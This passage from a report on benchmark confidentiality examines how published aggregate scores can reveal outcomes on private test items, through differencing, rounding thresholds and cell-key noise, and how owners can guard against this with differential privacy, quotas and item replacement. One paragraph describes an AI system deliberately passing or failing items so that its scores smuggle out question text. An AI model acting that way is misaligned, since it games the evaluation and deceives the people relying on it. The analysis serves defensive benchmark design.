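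A submitting developer can get around rounding by working close to a threshold. Suppose a system passes 600 of 1,000 items and the owner reports 60%. The developer has the system refuse easy items, one more in each submission, until the score drops to 59%, which happens when the number of passes falls from 595 to 594. The developer then restores the last easy item and has the system refuse the item they want to test. The score drops to 59% if the system had passed that item and stays at 60% if it had failed. The preparation takes at most ten refusals, and each outcome after that takes one submission. Rounding does slow recovery of the whole test. By the counting argument used for coin weighing, the minimum for 1,000 items rises from 166 submissions to about 370.

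The owner could make the threshold unpredictable by rounding at random. An agency rounding to multiples of 3, for example, might turn a count of 7 into 6 with probability two thirds and into 9 with probability one third, so the average stays at 7. But if the owner draws a new random number for every submission, a developer can submit the same replies a few dozen times and average the results to estimate the unrounded value.

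### Noise that stays the same

The *cell key method* prevents this kind of averaging by giving the same set of records the same noise every time. According to *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy* (2023), the Australian Bureau of Statistics developed it for TableBuilder, an online tool that lets users request the same census table any number of times.

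The agency first gives every person in the data a random number between 0 and 1, the *record key*. To publish a count, it adds up the record keys of the people in the cell and drops everything before the decimal point. The result is the *cell key*, which the agency looks up in a table of noise values. In the example from *Frequency tables*, a cell contains three men with the keys 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. These add up to 1.8, so the cell key is 0.8. For counts of three or more, the example uses these values:

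| Cell key | Noise |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | −1 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.7 | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | +1 |

The agency adds 1 and publishes a count of 4. It adjusts totals the same way, using their own cell keys, so the published table no longer adds up exactly.

A benchmark owner who gives each item a key has to decide which keys to add up. If the owner adds up the keys of all the items in a slice, every system has the same cell key for that slice, and with the values above, any two systems with at least three passes get the same noise. Suppose the noise on the overall score is +1. The original system's 27 passes become 28, and the 26 passes of the copy that refuses the chemistry item with a figure become 27. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the noise, so the developer learns that the original passed the item. A developer who knows their own system's true count can also work out the noise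 and remove it from every rival's score.

The other option is to add up only the keys of the items a system passed. This is closer to the census method, which adds up the keys of the people counted in a cell. Two systems that pass different items then usually have different cell keys, so their noise won't necessarily cancel.

*Confidentiality and Differential Privacy in the Dissemination of Frequency Tables* (Rinott, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2018) illustrates another weakness of this version with a factory where Bob is the only worker hired today. An intruder asks how many workers earn more than a certain amount, and how many of those have worked there for more than a day. Unless Bob earns more than that amount, both questions cover the same people and get the same noise. So if the two answers differ, Bob must earn more.

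The same reasoning works on the 40-item table. If the system had failed the chemistry item with a figure, its passes in chemistry and its passes on chemistry text items would be the same eight items, so the two published counts would be identical. Any difference between them therefore means that the system passed the figure item. With the noise values above, a pass produces a difference about 76% of the time, so a passive reader can often learn the outcome from a single report.

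A submitting developer can do the same by comparing the overall scores of two versions, one of which refuses the item. If the scores are equal, the developer can make both versions refuse an additional easy item, which changes the keys, and compare again. Even for an item with the least favourable key, comparing ten such pairs would miss a pass less than 1% of the time.

Also tying the noise to a question's wording would solve the problem with Bob, because the two questions are worded differently. But Rinott and colleagues note that a user could then describe the same group in several ways and average the answers. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) showed that averaging can work even if the same group always gets the same noise. The attack uses many different questions that have the same true answer. On a benchmark, for example,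 adding the easy and hard passes gives the same true total as adding the text and figure passes, but with different noise.

They tested the attack on synthetic data, using a simulation of the TableBuilder algorithm with noise of up to 2 in either direction. With 400 questions per value, they recovered the exact counts for a column with more than 100 values, including small counts that the algorithm had replaced with 0. A report with a few dozen slices gives a passive reader far fewer sums than that, but a developer can create more by submitting more versions.

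An owner who adds noise to counts also has to leave out exact averages, because readers can use them to work out the true counts. In another example from *Frequency tables*, an office publishes noisy counts of 9 and 14 for two groups and 19 for both together, each off by at most 2. It also publishes the exact average ages, which are 11.25 and 7.92 for the two groups and 9.25 for both together. Six combinations of true counts within those limits add up, but only 8, 12 and 20 also make the total ages add up. A benchmark owner would create the same problem by publishing noisy pass counts next to the exact average cost of a passed task.

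### Differential privacy and its price

Asghar and Kaafar conclude that noise should grow with the number of questions an agency answers. *Differential privacy* specifies by how much. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of outcomes that differ only on one item, and let *M* be the random procedure that turns outcomes into published figures. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible publications,

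P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

The number ε is the *privacy budget*. At ε = 1, no publication can be more than 2.7 times as likely with one set of outcomes as with the other. A reader who starts with even odds that a system passed an item can end up at most 73% sure. This holds whatever else the reader knows, so the owner can publish the method and its settings. Rinott and colleagues call the choice of ε a policy decision and mention 2.3 as one possible limit, at which the same reader could end up at most 91% sure.

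The standard method adds noise from the *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its *scale*, which is also the average size of the error, has to equal the most that one item can change the figure, divided by ε. On a slice of *n* items, one outcome changes the accuracy by 100/*n* points. Under *simple composition*, the budgets of all the figures that an item enters add up. If an item enters *m* figures and the owner divides the budget equally, each figure gets ε/*m* and needs noise of scale

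100*m* ÷ (*n*ε) percentage points.

Suppose each item belongs to three slices, one each for subject, format and difficulty, and the owner publishes every slice's score for 20 systems. Each item then affects 60 published scores. With 50 items per slice and a total privacy budget of 1, the noise scale is 100 × 60 ÷ 50 = 120 percentage points, which makes the scores useless. With 5,000 items per slice, the noise scale is 1.2 points.

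Noise from the normal distribution, also called *Gaussian* noise, needs a slightly weaker guarantee. It adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, here 0.00001. In return, the noise grows only with the square root of the number of figures. The table compares the standard deviation of the noise, in percentage points, for 60 figures per item:

| Noise and total budget | 50 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
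|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, ε = 1 | 170 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1 | 58 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| Laplace, ε = 5 | 34 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian, ε = 5 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

A score also varies by chance because the test is only a sample of possible questions. For a system that passes 70% of items, the standard error is about 6.5 points on 50 items and 0.65 points on 5,000. Gaussian noise with a budget of 1 would therefore be tolerable on a slice of 5,000 items, but even a budget of 5 adds too much noise on a slice of 50. A budget of 5 also guarantees very little protection, because a reader who starts with even odds on a guess could end up more than 99% sure of it.

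The owner could give a weaker guarantee that protects each system's outcome on an item separately. Each outcome affects only three figures, so the scale of the Laplace noise for 50 items falls from 120 points to 6. But a developer could submit 20 versions of a system that give the same reply to an item, then combine the 20 noisy results to reduce the noise.

Unlike rounding and cell keys, differential privacy limits what a submitting developer can learn about an item, as long as the owner counts every submission. Suppose the owner publishes only overall scores on a 1,000-item test and allows 200 submissions, about as many as coin weighing needs. With a total privacy budget of 1, the Gaussian noise added to each score would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. Once the budget runs out, the owner has to stop scoring, replace the items or accept a weaker guarantee.

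### A benchmark that reveals its own data

*Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that lets outsiders test fraud detectors on its private records. The records form a graph, in which lines connect related accounts or transactions. The company runs each detector on the whole graph and publishes the detector's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks items.

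The attacker submits a program that first checks whether two particular accounts are connected. If they are, the program runs a good fraud detector; otherwise it guesses at random. A high AUC therefore means the accounts are connected, and a low one means they aren't. The attacker can use the same trick to answer any yes-or-no question about the data.

NIST runs a similar test for face recognition, in which a program searches a private collection for the person in a given photo. To learn whether Bob is in the collection, an attacker submits a program that looks for Bob first and works properly only if it finds him. Goldberg and colleagues simulated this with public photos of celebrities and freely available software. They correctly identified 98% of the people in the collection, with no false matches. They reported the weakness to NIST, which took steps to make it harder to exploit.

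An AI benchmark has the same weakness if a system can keep notes between items. The system could choose how many items to pass so that its score encodes text from a question. A score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, enough to encode two letters. If the owner publishes ten slices of 100 items each, a single submission can encode about 14 letters. The system has to know which of its replies are right, which is easy for one that passes nearly everything. Clearing its memory after each item limits it to one pass-or-fail signal per item.

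Goldberg and colleagues then tried to publish the detectors' scores with differential privacy. This is especially hard on a graph, because changing one account's connections can affect the fraud scores of all the others. In the worst case, the AUC can move all the way from 0 to 1, and noise large enough to mask a change that large would hide the result.

They tried two ways around this on networks of Yelp reviewers, Amazon reviewers, academic peer reviewers and Bitcoin transactions. The first divides the graph into parts, runs the detector on each and publishes the average AUC with noise. Each account can affect only one part, so the average needs less noise. But dividing the graph cuts many connections, which raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. The noise also grows when the company ranks several detectors. With five parts and a total privacy budget of 5, the Laplace scale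 is 0.04 for one detector and 0.4 for each of ten. On the Yelp data, a good detector had an AUC of 0.73 and a poor one 0.34, so noise of 0.4 is about as large as the difference between them.

The second method measures some properties of the graph, adds noise to the measurements and generates an artificial graph to match. The company can then test any number of detectors on the artificial graph without using more of the budget. With a budget of 5, the number of connections in the Yelp graph was off by about 1%. But the number of triangles, groups of three accounts that are all connected to each other, was off by 99%, and in the Bitcoin graph the error was 117 times the true number. More realistic models of the graph needed more measurements, so the noise affected them more. Neither method was consistently better, and the paper concludes that current methods don't give useful results on graphs.

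Most AI benchmarks grade each item separately, so one item can change an accuracy by at most 1/*n*. Their owners can therefore expect the smaller losses in the noise table above. Owners can also use less of the privacy budget by publishing less. For example, Goldberg and colleagues describe a method that adds noise to every score but announces only the winner's name. The amount of budget it uses doesn't grow with the number of systems.

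### Fewer scores per developer

A quota limits how many outcomes a developer can recover. At ten submissions per year, coin weighing on a 1,000-item test would take about 20 years. But the developer needs only two submissions to learn one outcome. It can also get more submissions by registering under several names or cooperating with other developers.

Combining noise with a limit on the number of questions doesn't necessarily help. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) attacked Diffix, a commercial database system whose noise depends on both the conditions in a question and the people who meet them. They subtracted the answers to similar questions to cancel part of the noise, then used the remaining noise to infer a private attribute. With at most 32 questions per person, they could target 55% of the people in their datasets and infer the attribute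 with 92% accuracy. They concluded that limiting the number of questions would not stop the attack.

The strictest quota allows each developer a single score. By default, Scale AI lists a system on its SEAL leaderboards only if the developer has never had a system tested on those prompts. A developer acting alone then can't carry out the attack, because it has no second score to compare. Without exceptions, this rule would leave the ranking out of date, so Scale AI still lists major launches, but greys out their entries and marks them as carrying a risk of overfitting.

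A contest can also delay the score on its private tasks until it closes. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the roughly 10,000 scores reported on ARC Prize's earlier private tasks had created a substantial risk of overfitting. For its 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed running scores on other tasks and scored the private ones only once, after the contest closed. Teams also had to publish their code before they saw this final score, so anyone could check it for suspicious rules (*ARC Prize 2025*).

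Allowing one run per public release is weaker, because a developer with frequent releases still gets many scores. On its main leaderboard, ARC Prize accepts commercial systems only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that paying customers discourage companies from tailoring a system to the test. Customers would certainly notice if a system refused all chemistry questions, but they would hardly notice if it refused only one.

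### A different random subset for each run

An owner could also score each submission on a new random half of the test. If a system passes 70% of 1,000 items, two identical submissions would typically score about 2 points apart. Refusing to answer one item that the system had passed lowers the expected score by only 0.1 points, so a developer would need thousands of submissions to detect the difference.

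But the developer can remove this variation by refusing every item except one. If the score is above zero, the system passed that item. If the score is zero, the system failed the item or the owner didn't draw it, and after five submissions there is a 97% chance that the owner has drawn it at least once. The owner could withhold scores below 50%, which would force the developer to include hundreds of correct replies and bring the variation back. The minimum would have to apply to the score on the random half, because withholding a score based on the full test could itself reveal an outcome.

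The owner also has to keep the draw secret. If the owner sends only the drawn prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can see which items each score covers. Each run then gives the developer a score for another known set of items, without the developer having to refuse any prompts. A safer procedure is to collect replies to all the items and then grade a random half of them.

In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Blanc (2023) proves that results stay representative of new data as long as each answer comes from a random subsample and contains little information. This holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. It protects a ranking from overfitting, as the Ladder and the Frontier Ladder do, but it doesn't guarantee that a single item stays secret.

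### Running the system in isolation

ARC Prize runs each entry in its current contest on Kaggle without internet access, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. The developer sees neither the prompts nor the replies, so a developer who works out whether an entry got a task right still can't tell what the answer was.

The developer can still learn outcomes by building in a rule for which questions to refuse, and the smuggling attack also works under isolation. Isolation therefore works best with a strict limit on the number of scores.

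### Replacing the items

If the owner retires items after use, the recovered outcomes are of no use on future tests. With new items for every submission, no two submissions' scores would share an item, and differencing between submissions would be impossible. A compromise that needs fewer new items is to replace a tenth of the test in each round. Each item then stays in use for ten rounds, so a developer with one submission per round gets at most ten scores that include it.

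Replacing items also reduces the noise needed. If each item is used to test five systems instead of 20, it enters 15 figures instead of 60, and the Laplace scale on a 50-item slice falls from 120 points to 30. That is still far too much, but on 5,000 items the scale would be only 0.3 points.

The new items have to be about as hard as the old ones, or scores from different rounds won't be comparable. The Thai law benchmark suggests that this is possible. Akarajaradwong and colleagues divided their items into similar sets, and the scores of 13 systems on the private test set and the public validation set differed by only 0.05 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 10. The reserve should produce similar scores, because it comes from the same pool.

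Writing new items takes a lot of work. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), continually refreshing the consortium's safety benchmark requires many contributors, quality checks on each new prompt, and measures of whether the whole set still covers every hazard.

In some fields, a program can do most of the work of making new test cases. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on electricity networks that stores no held-out cases. A program uses a secret random seed to change values in a public case, such as the power demand or the location of a fault, and keeps the new case only if a reference program can still solve it. The owner can create a new test by changing the seed, but a developer can still train on the public cases and learn how to solve that type of problem.

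Statistical agencies can't replace people in this way. A person's illness or income remains private after the census is over, so an agency has to protect old tables as well as new ones. But a benchmark owner can retire an item and publish its text, reference answer and every system's result on it, so readers would eventually see the chemistry result that suppression had hidden.

However, the owner should retire all the items in a slice together. If the owner retires nine of a slice's ten items and publishes their outcomes, a reader can subtract them from the old slice score and learn the outcome of the tenth, which is still in use.

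## What do benchmark owners publish and withhold now?

In October 2026, the consortium MLCommons published scores from a new safety benchmark but left out most of the results table. Of the policies described below, this one comes closest to cell suppression, although MLCommons has other reasons for it.

### A table with only its totals

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well eight openly available AI systems withstand *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. It covers eleven hazards, such as violent crime and hate, and each hazard has 24 harmful requests, called seed prompts. Each system receives the seed prompts in both plain and disguised form, and its *resilience gap* is the difference between its shares of safe replies to the two forms.

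MLCommons publishes an overall grade and a resilience gap for each system. For each hazard and each category of attack, it publishes a combined result for all eight systems. It withholds each system's results on individual hazards and attack categories, along with the attack prompts. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions.

One reason to withhold a breakdown by system and hazard is that it could show an attacker which system to try for a particular purpose. Nobody can centrally fix an openly available system once people have downloaded it. Maple and colleagues judged each result by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the harm they expected, because a published result can't be taken back.

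They also lacked reliable margins of error. An AI evaluator decides whether each reply breaks the rules, and its error rate was still above their target. The samples are also small. If a system gave unsafe replies to 3 of 24 prompts, its unsafe reply rate would be 12.5%, with a standard error of about 7 points even if the evaluator made no mistakes. A member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted this as a condition.

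Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret partly so that developers can't tune their systems to them. They don't give differencing as a reason, and their disclosure policy doesn't address what readers could work out about the withheld results from the published ones.

The published results are the margins of a table with eight rows and eleven columns, and margins limit every cell. Suppose a system gave *r* unsafe replies in total, all systems together gave *c* on one hazard, and the grand total is *N*. The number *x* of unsafe replies from that system on that hazard must satisfy

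max(0, *r* + *c* − *N*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*r*, *c*).

The upper limit holds because a cell can't exceed its row or column total. The lower limit holds because the other systems gave only *N* − *r* unsafe replies, so at most that many of the *c* unsafe replies on this hazard can be theirs.

In an invented example, three systems each receive 20 prompts on each of three hazards. The owner publishes only the totals of unsafe replies, and the ranges are the feasibility intervals that a reader can calculate:

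| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Hazard 3 | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 2 |
| System B | 0–3 | 0–5 | 0–5 | 5 |
| System C | 0–3 | 7–12 | 15–20 | 30 |
| All systems | 3 | 12 | 22 | 37 |

Systems A and B gave only 7 unsafe replies between them, so at least 15 of the 22 on hazard 3 came from system C. System C can't have given more than 20 there, because hazard 3 has only 20 prompts. This limit raises system C's minimum on hazard 2 from the formula's 5 to 7, because C gave 30 unsafe replies in total, of which at most 20 were on hazard 3 and 3 on hazard 1.

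These totals don't reveal whether any particular reply was unsafe, so they protect the test items well. They protect the systems less well, because someone looking for a system to misuse learns that C gives unsafe replies to at least three quarters of the prompts on hazard 3. How much the margins reveal depends on the numbers, so an owner can find out only by calculating the intervals before publication.

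MLCommons's next steps could expose a withheld result more directly. It plans to publish each system's results by hazard once it can give margins of error, but it expects to keep the results for indiscriminate weapons pooled across systems. If it published a system's exact rates overall and on the other ten hazards, a reader could work out the weapons result by subtraction. To prevent this, MLCommons could leave weapons out of the overall rate or withhold a second hazard's result for every system.

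Adding a system could have a similar effect. If a later release pooled nine systems instead of eight on the same prompts, subtracting the old pooled result from the new one would give the ninth system's result. MLCommons plans to add more attacks and improve its evaluator in version 1.1, and either change would make this subtraction unreliable.

### A benchmark that publishes every slice

By contrast, Akarajaradwong and colleagues publish every system's score in every domain of their Thai law benchmark, so there is no hidden domain score to recover. Developers can't submit systems, because the owners run every test. But 13 of the 33 systems are available only through their providers' servers, which therefore receive the 500 secret test items.

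Each domain has 29 or 30 of these items, each marked from 0 to 10. If a system's mark on one item fell from 10 to 0, its score in that domain would drop by about 0.3 points and its overall score by about 0.02. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran 13 open systems three times on all 1,670 items, with a search tool, the spread in a system's overall score was as large as 0.09 points. The effect of a single item would therefore be hard to detect unless a system returned stored replies.

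A less obvious problem is that subtraction could reveal scores on the 672 items in reserve. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report scores for the same 13 systems on the full set, the test set and a public validation set of 498 items. The full set consists of the test set, the validation set and the reserve. A reader who had domain scores on the first three from the same runs could convert them to total marks, then subtract the test and validation marks from the full-set marks to get the reserve score in each domain. Traffic and transport law has only 63 items in the full set. If the validation set has 29 or 30 of them, as the test set does, the subtraction would give the score on just three to five items, which the owners have never used in a ranking.

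The small domains also limit what the reserve can replace. A domain needs at least 87 items to fill three sets of 29, and eight of the 17 domains have fewer. Securities and finance has 56, which isn't enough for two sets. If the test set leaked, the owners could draw 500 items from the reserve, but not 29 or 30 in every domain. They would have to prepare new items for the smallest domains or publish less precise scores for them.

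### ARC Prize after 10,000 scores

ARC Prize changed its contest rules after entries had received roughly 10,000 scores on its earlier private set. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on this set rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024.

In 2025, ARC Prize moved the running scores to its semi-private tasks and kept the private ones for the final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* counts 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team. Scores therefore kept accumulating, but on the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize also uses to rank commercial systems. Contestants can't see these tasks, but prize winners publish their code, so anything the winners learned from the running scores can reach other developers.

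ARC Prize kept this split for 2026, the last year it uses ARC-AGI-2 for an official contest. It also kept the rule that teams must publish their solutions before they see their private scores, and applies that rule to all three 2026 tracks.

In the newer ARC-AGI-3, systems must work out the rules of small games, called environments, without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial systems, and 55 fully private ones for the contest. The official leaderboard gives a total score without a breakdown by environment.

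Readers can learn a lot from a total that is close to zero. At the launch in March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. This is the average of the 55 environment scores, none of which can be negative. Even if the system had earned all of its points in one environment, it would have scored less than 6% there, so readers know it did very badly in every environment.

ARC Prize sets no fixed limit on how many scores a developer can get. It chooses which systems to test, and warns developers not to expect repeated feedback for improving their systems. It can also remove results and bar developers who target its private tasks. But it often tests the same system at several reasoning levels, which gives the developer several scores on the same tasks. Each score comes from a single run, so on ARC-AGI-2 it is easier to convert into a number of passes than an average over several runs would be.

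### Other private sets

FrontierMath has had 338 problems since June 2026, 12 of them public. Epoch AI reports separate scores for the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the 41 in Tier 4, where each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. Its announcements have sometimes given more detail, as with the GPT-5.2 Pro results discussed earlier.

OpenAI has much better access to FrontierMath than other developers do. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see these problems and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI may test any company's systems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore work out how one of its systems did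 on the holdout set by subtracting the system's score on the problems OpenAI can see from its total score.

In the June update, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems, removed 12, and kept the rest in use. It has not replaced the problems with a new set.

*GUIGuard-Bench*, the test with private screenshots, has stricter release rules. Its owners limit what companies may do with the data, keep the aggregate private scores separate from the public ones, and never release predictions for single items.

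To make results auditable, they also record the exact version of the dataset, code, prompts and AI judge for each test. This is good practice, but it helps with differencing because a reader can tell which scores are comparable. The rule against releasing single predictions doesn't prevent a developer from comparing two aggregate scores.

AIcrowd's ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC Prize, explicitly limits submissions. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announces a cut from 50 submissions per team per day to 10. A team could still make 200 submissions in 20 days, about as many as coin weighing needs for 1,000 pass-or-fail items. But the submitted programs work on randomly generated neural networks, so the organisers can easily make new networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* explains that the final ranking depends only on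 networks generated from secret seeds that neither phase has used, so outcomes recovered from the public leaderboard would be useless for that ranking.

The table compares these policies. A dash means that the rules described here don't specify anything:

| Benchmark | Smallest regular slice | Limit on scoring | Who else can see the prompts | Replacement of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons Jailbreak | 24 seed prompts, pooled across eight systems | MLCommons selects the systems | Authorised reviewers | — |
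| Thai law benchmark | 29 items | The owners run every test | Providers of systems tested on their own servers | 672 items in reserve |
| ARC-AGI-2 contest | 120 tasks for the final score | Final scores only after the contest | A few trusted parties | Last official contest in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard | 55 environments | ARC Prize selects the systems | Providers that agree not to keep them | New benchmark version about once a year |
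| FrontierMath | 41 problems | — | OpenAI, for a subset | Faulty problems corrected or removed |
| GUIGuard-Bench | Aggregate scores only | — | Operators that keep only temporary logs | — |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | — | 10 submissions per team per day | — | New networks for the final ranking |

A developer would benefit most from a benchmark that combines small slices, frequent scoring and fixed items, but none of the policies in the table clearly allows all three. The Thai law benchmark has the smallest regular slices for individual systems, but its owners decide when to run a test. The White-Box contest allows by far the most submissions, but its organisers replace the test before the final ranking.

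### Does anyone check for differencing?

None of the rules described here set a minimum number of items per slice or require owners to hide further slices that would reveal a hidden one. They also don't require owners to check what readers could calculate from the published scores. MLCommons does withhold cells, but it decides by the type of hazard and the quality of the measurement. Its conditions could allow it to publish a result for a slice with very few items, as long as the result came with a margin of error.

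Owners look for signs of leaked items. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compare each system's score on the test set with its score on the public validation set. They take a much higher validation score as a sign that a system has trained on the public items. A leak of the secret test items would instead raise the test score. For the 13 open systems, the two scores differed by at most 0.16 points.

ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores much less strictly for ARC-AGI-3 than for ARC-AGI-2. When it verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points, equivalent to full marks on eight of the 55 environments. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public environments as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones, so ARC Prize now expects higher scores on the semi-private set. A leak would also raise those scores,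 so a moderate leak could be mistaken for the expected difference.

None of these owners' documents describes anyone using published slices to recover a private item's outcome. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the owners don't describe any check that would detect it. The clearest examples of recovered outcomes are researchers' own demonstrations, such as Whitehill's attack on a Kaggle contest.

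Owners have documented other kinds of leakage. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but in its reasoning the system still matched the numbers to the colours ARC Prize uses for them. *ARC Prize 2025* treats this as strong evidence that the system had learned from a lot of ARC data. That data could have come from public tasks, so the result doesn't show that any private task had leaked.

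Learning from public tasks can still inflate private scores if the two sets are very similar. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer could have an AI system generate millions of similar tasks, solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize therefore made the private environments in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

Contest organisers have also caught entrants who appeared to be evading submission rules. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on marking structures in medical scans. They counted only each team's latest submission, but later found several accounts that seemed to belong to the same group, because a detailed breakdown showed identical scores across many structures and test cases. The account holders didn't reply to questions, so the organisers removed the duplicate entries. A matching overall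 score would have been much weaker evidence, because two unrelated systems can easily tie.
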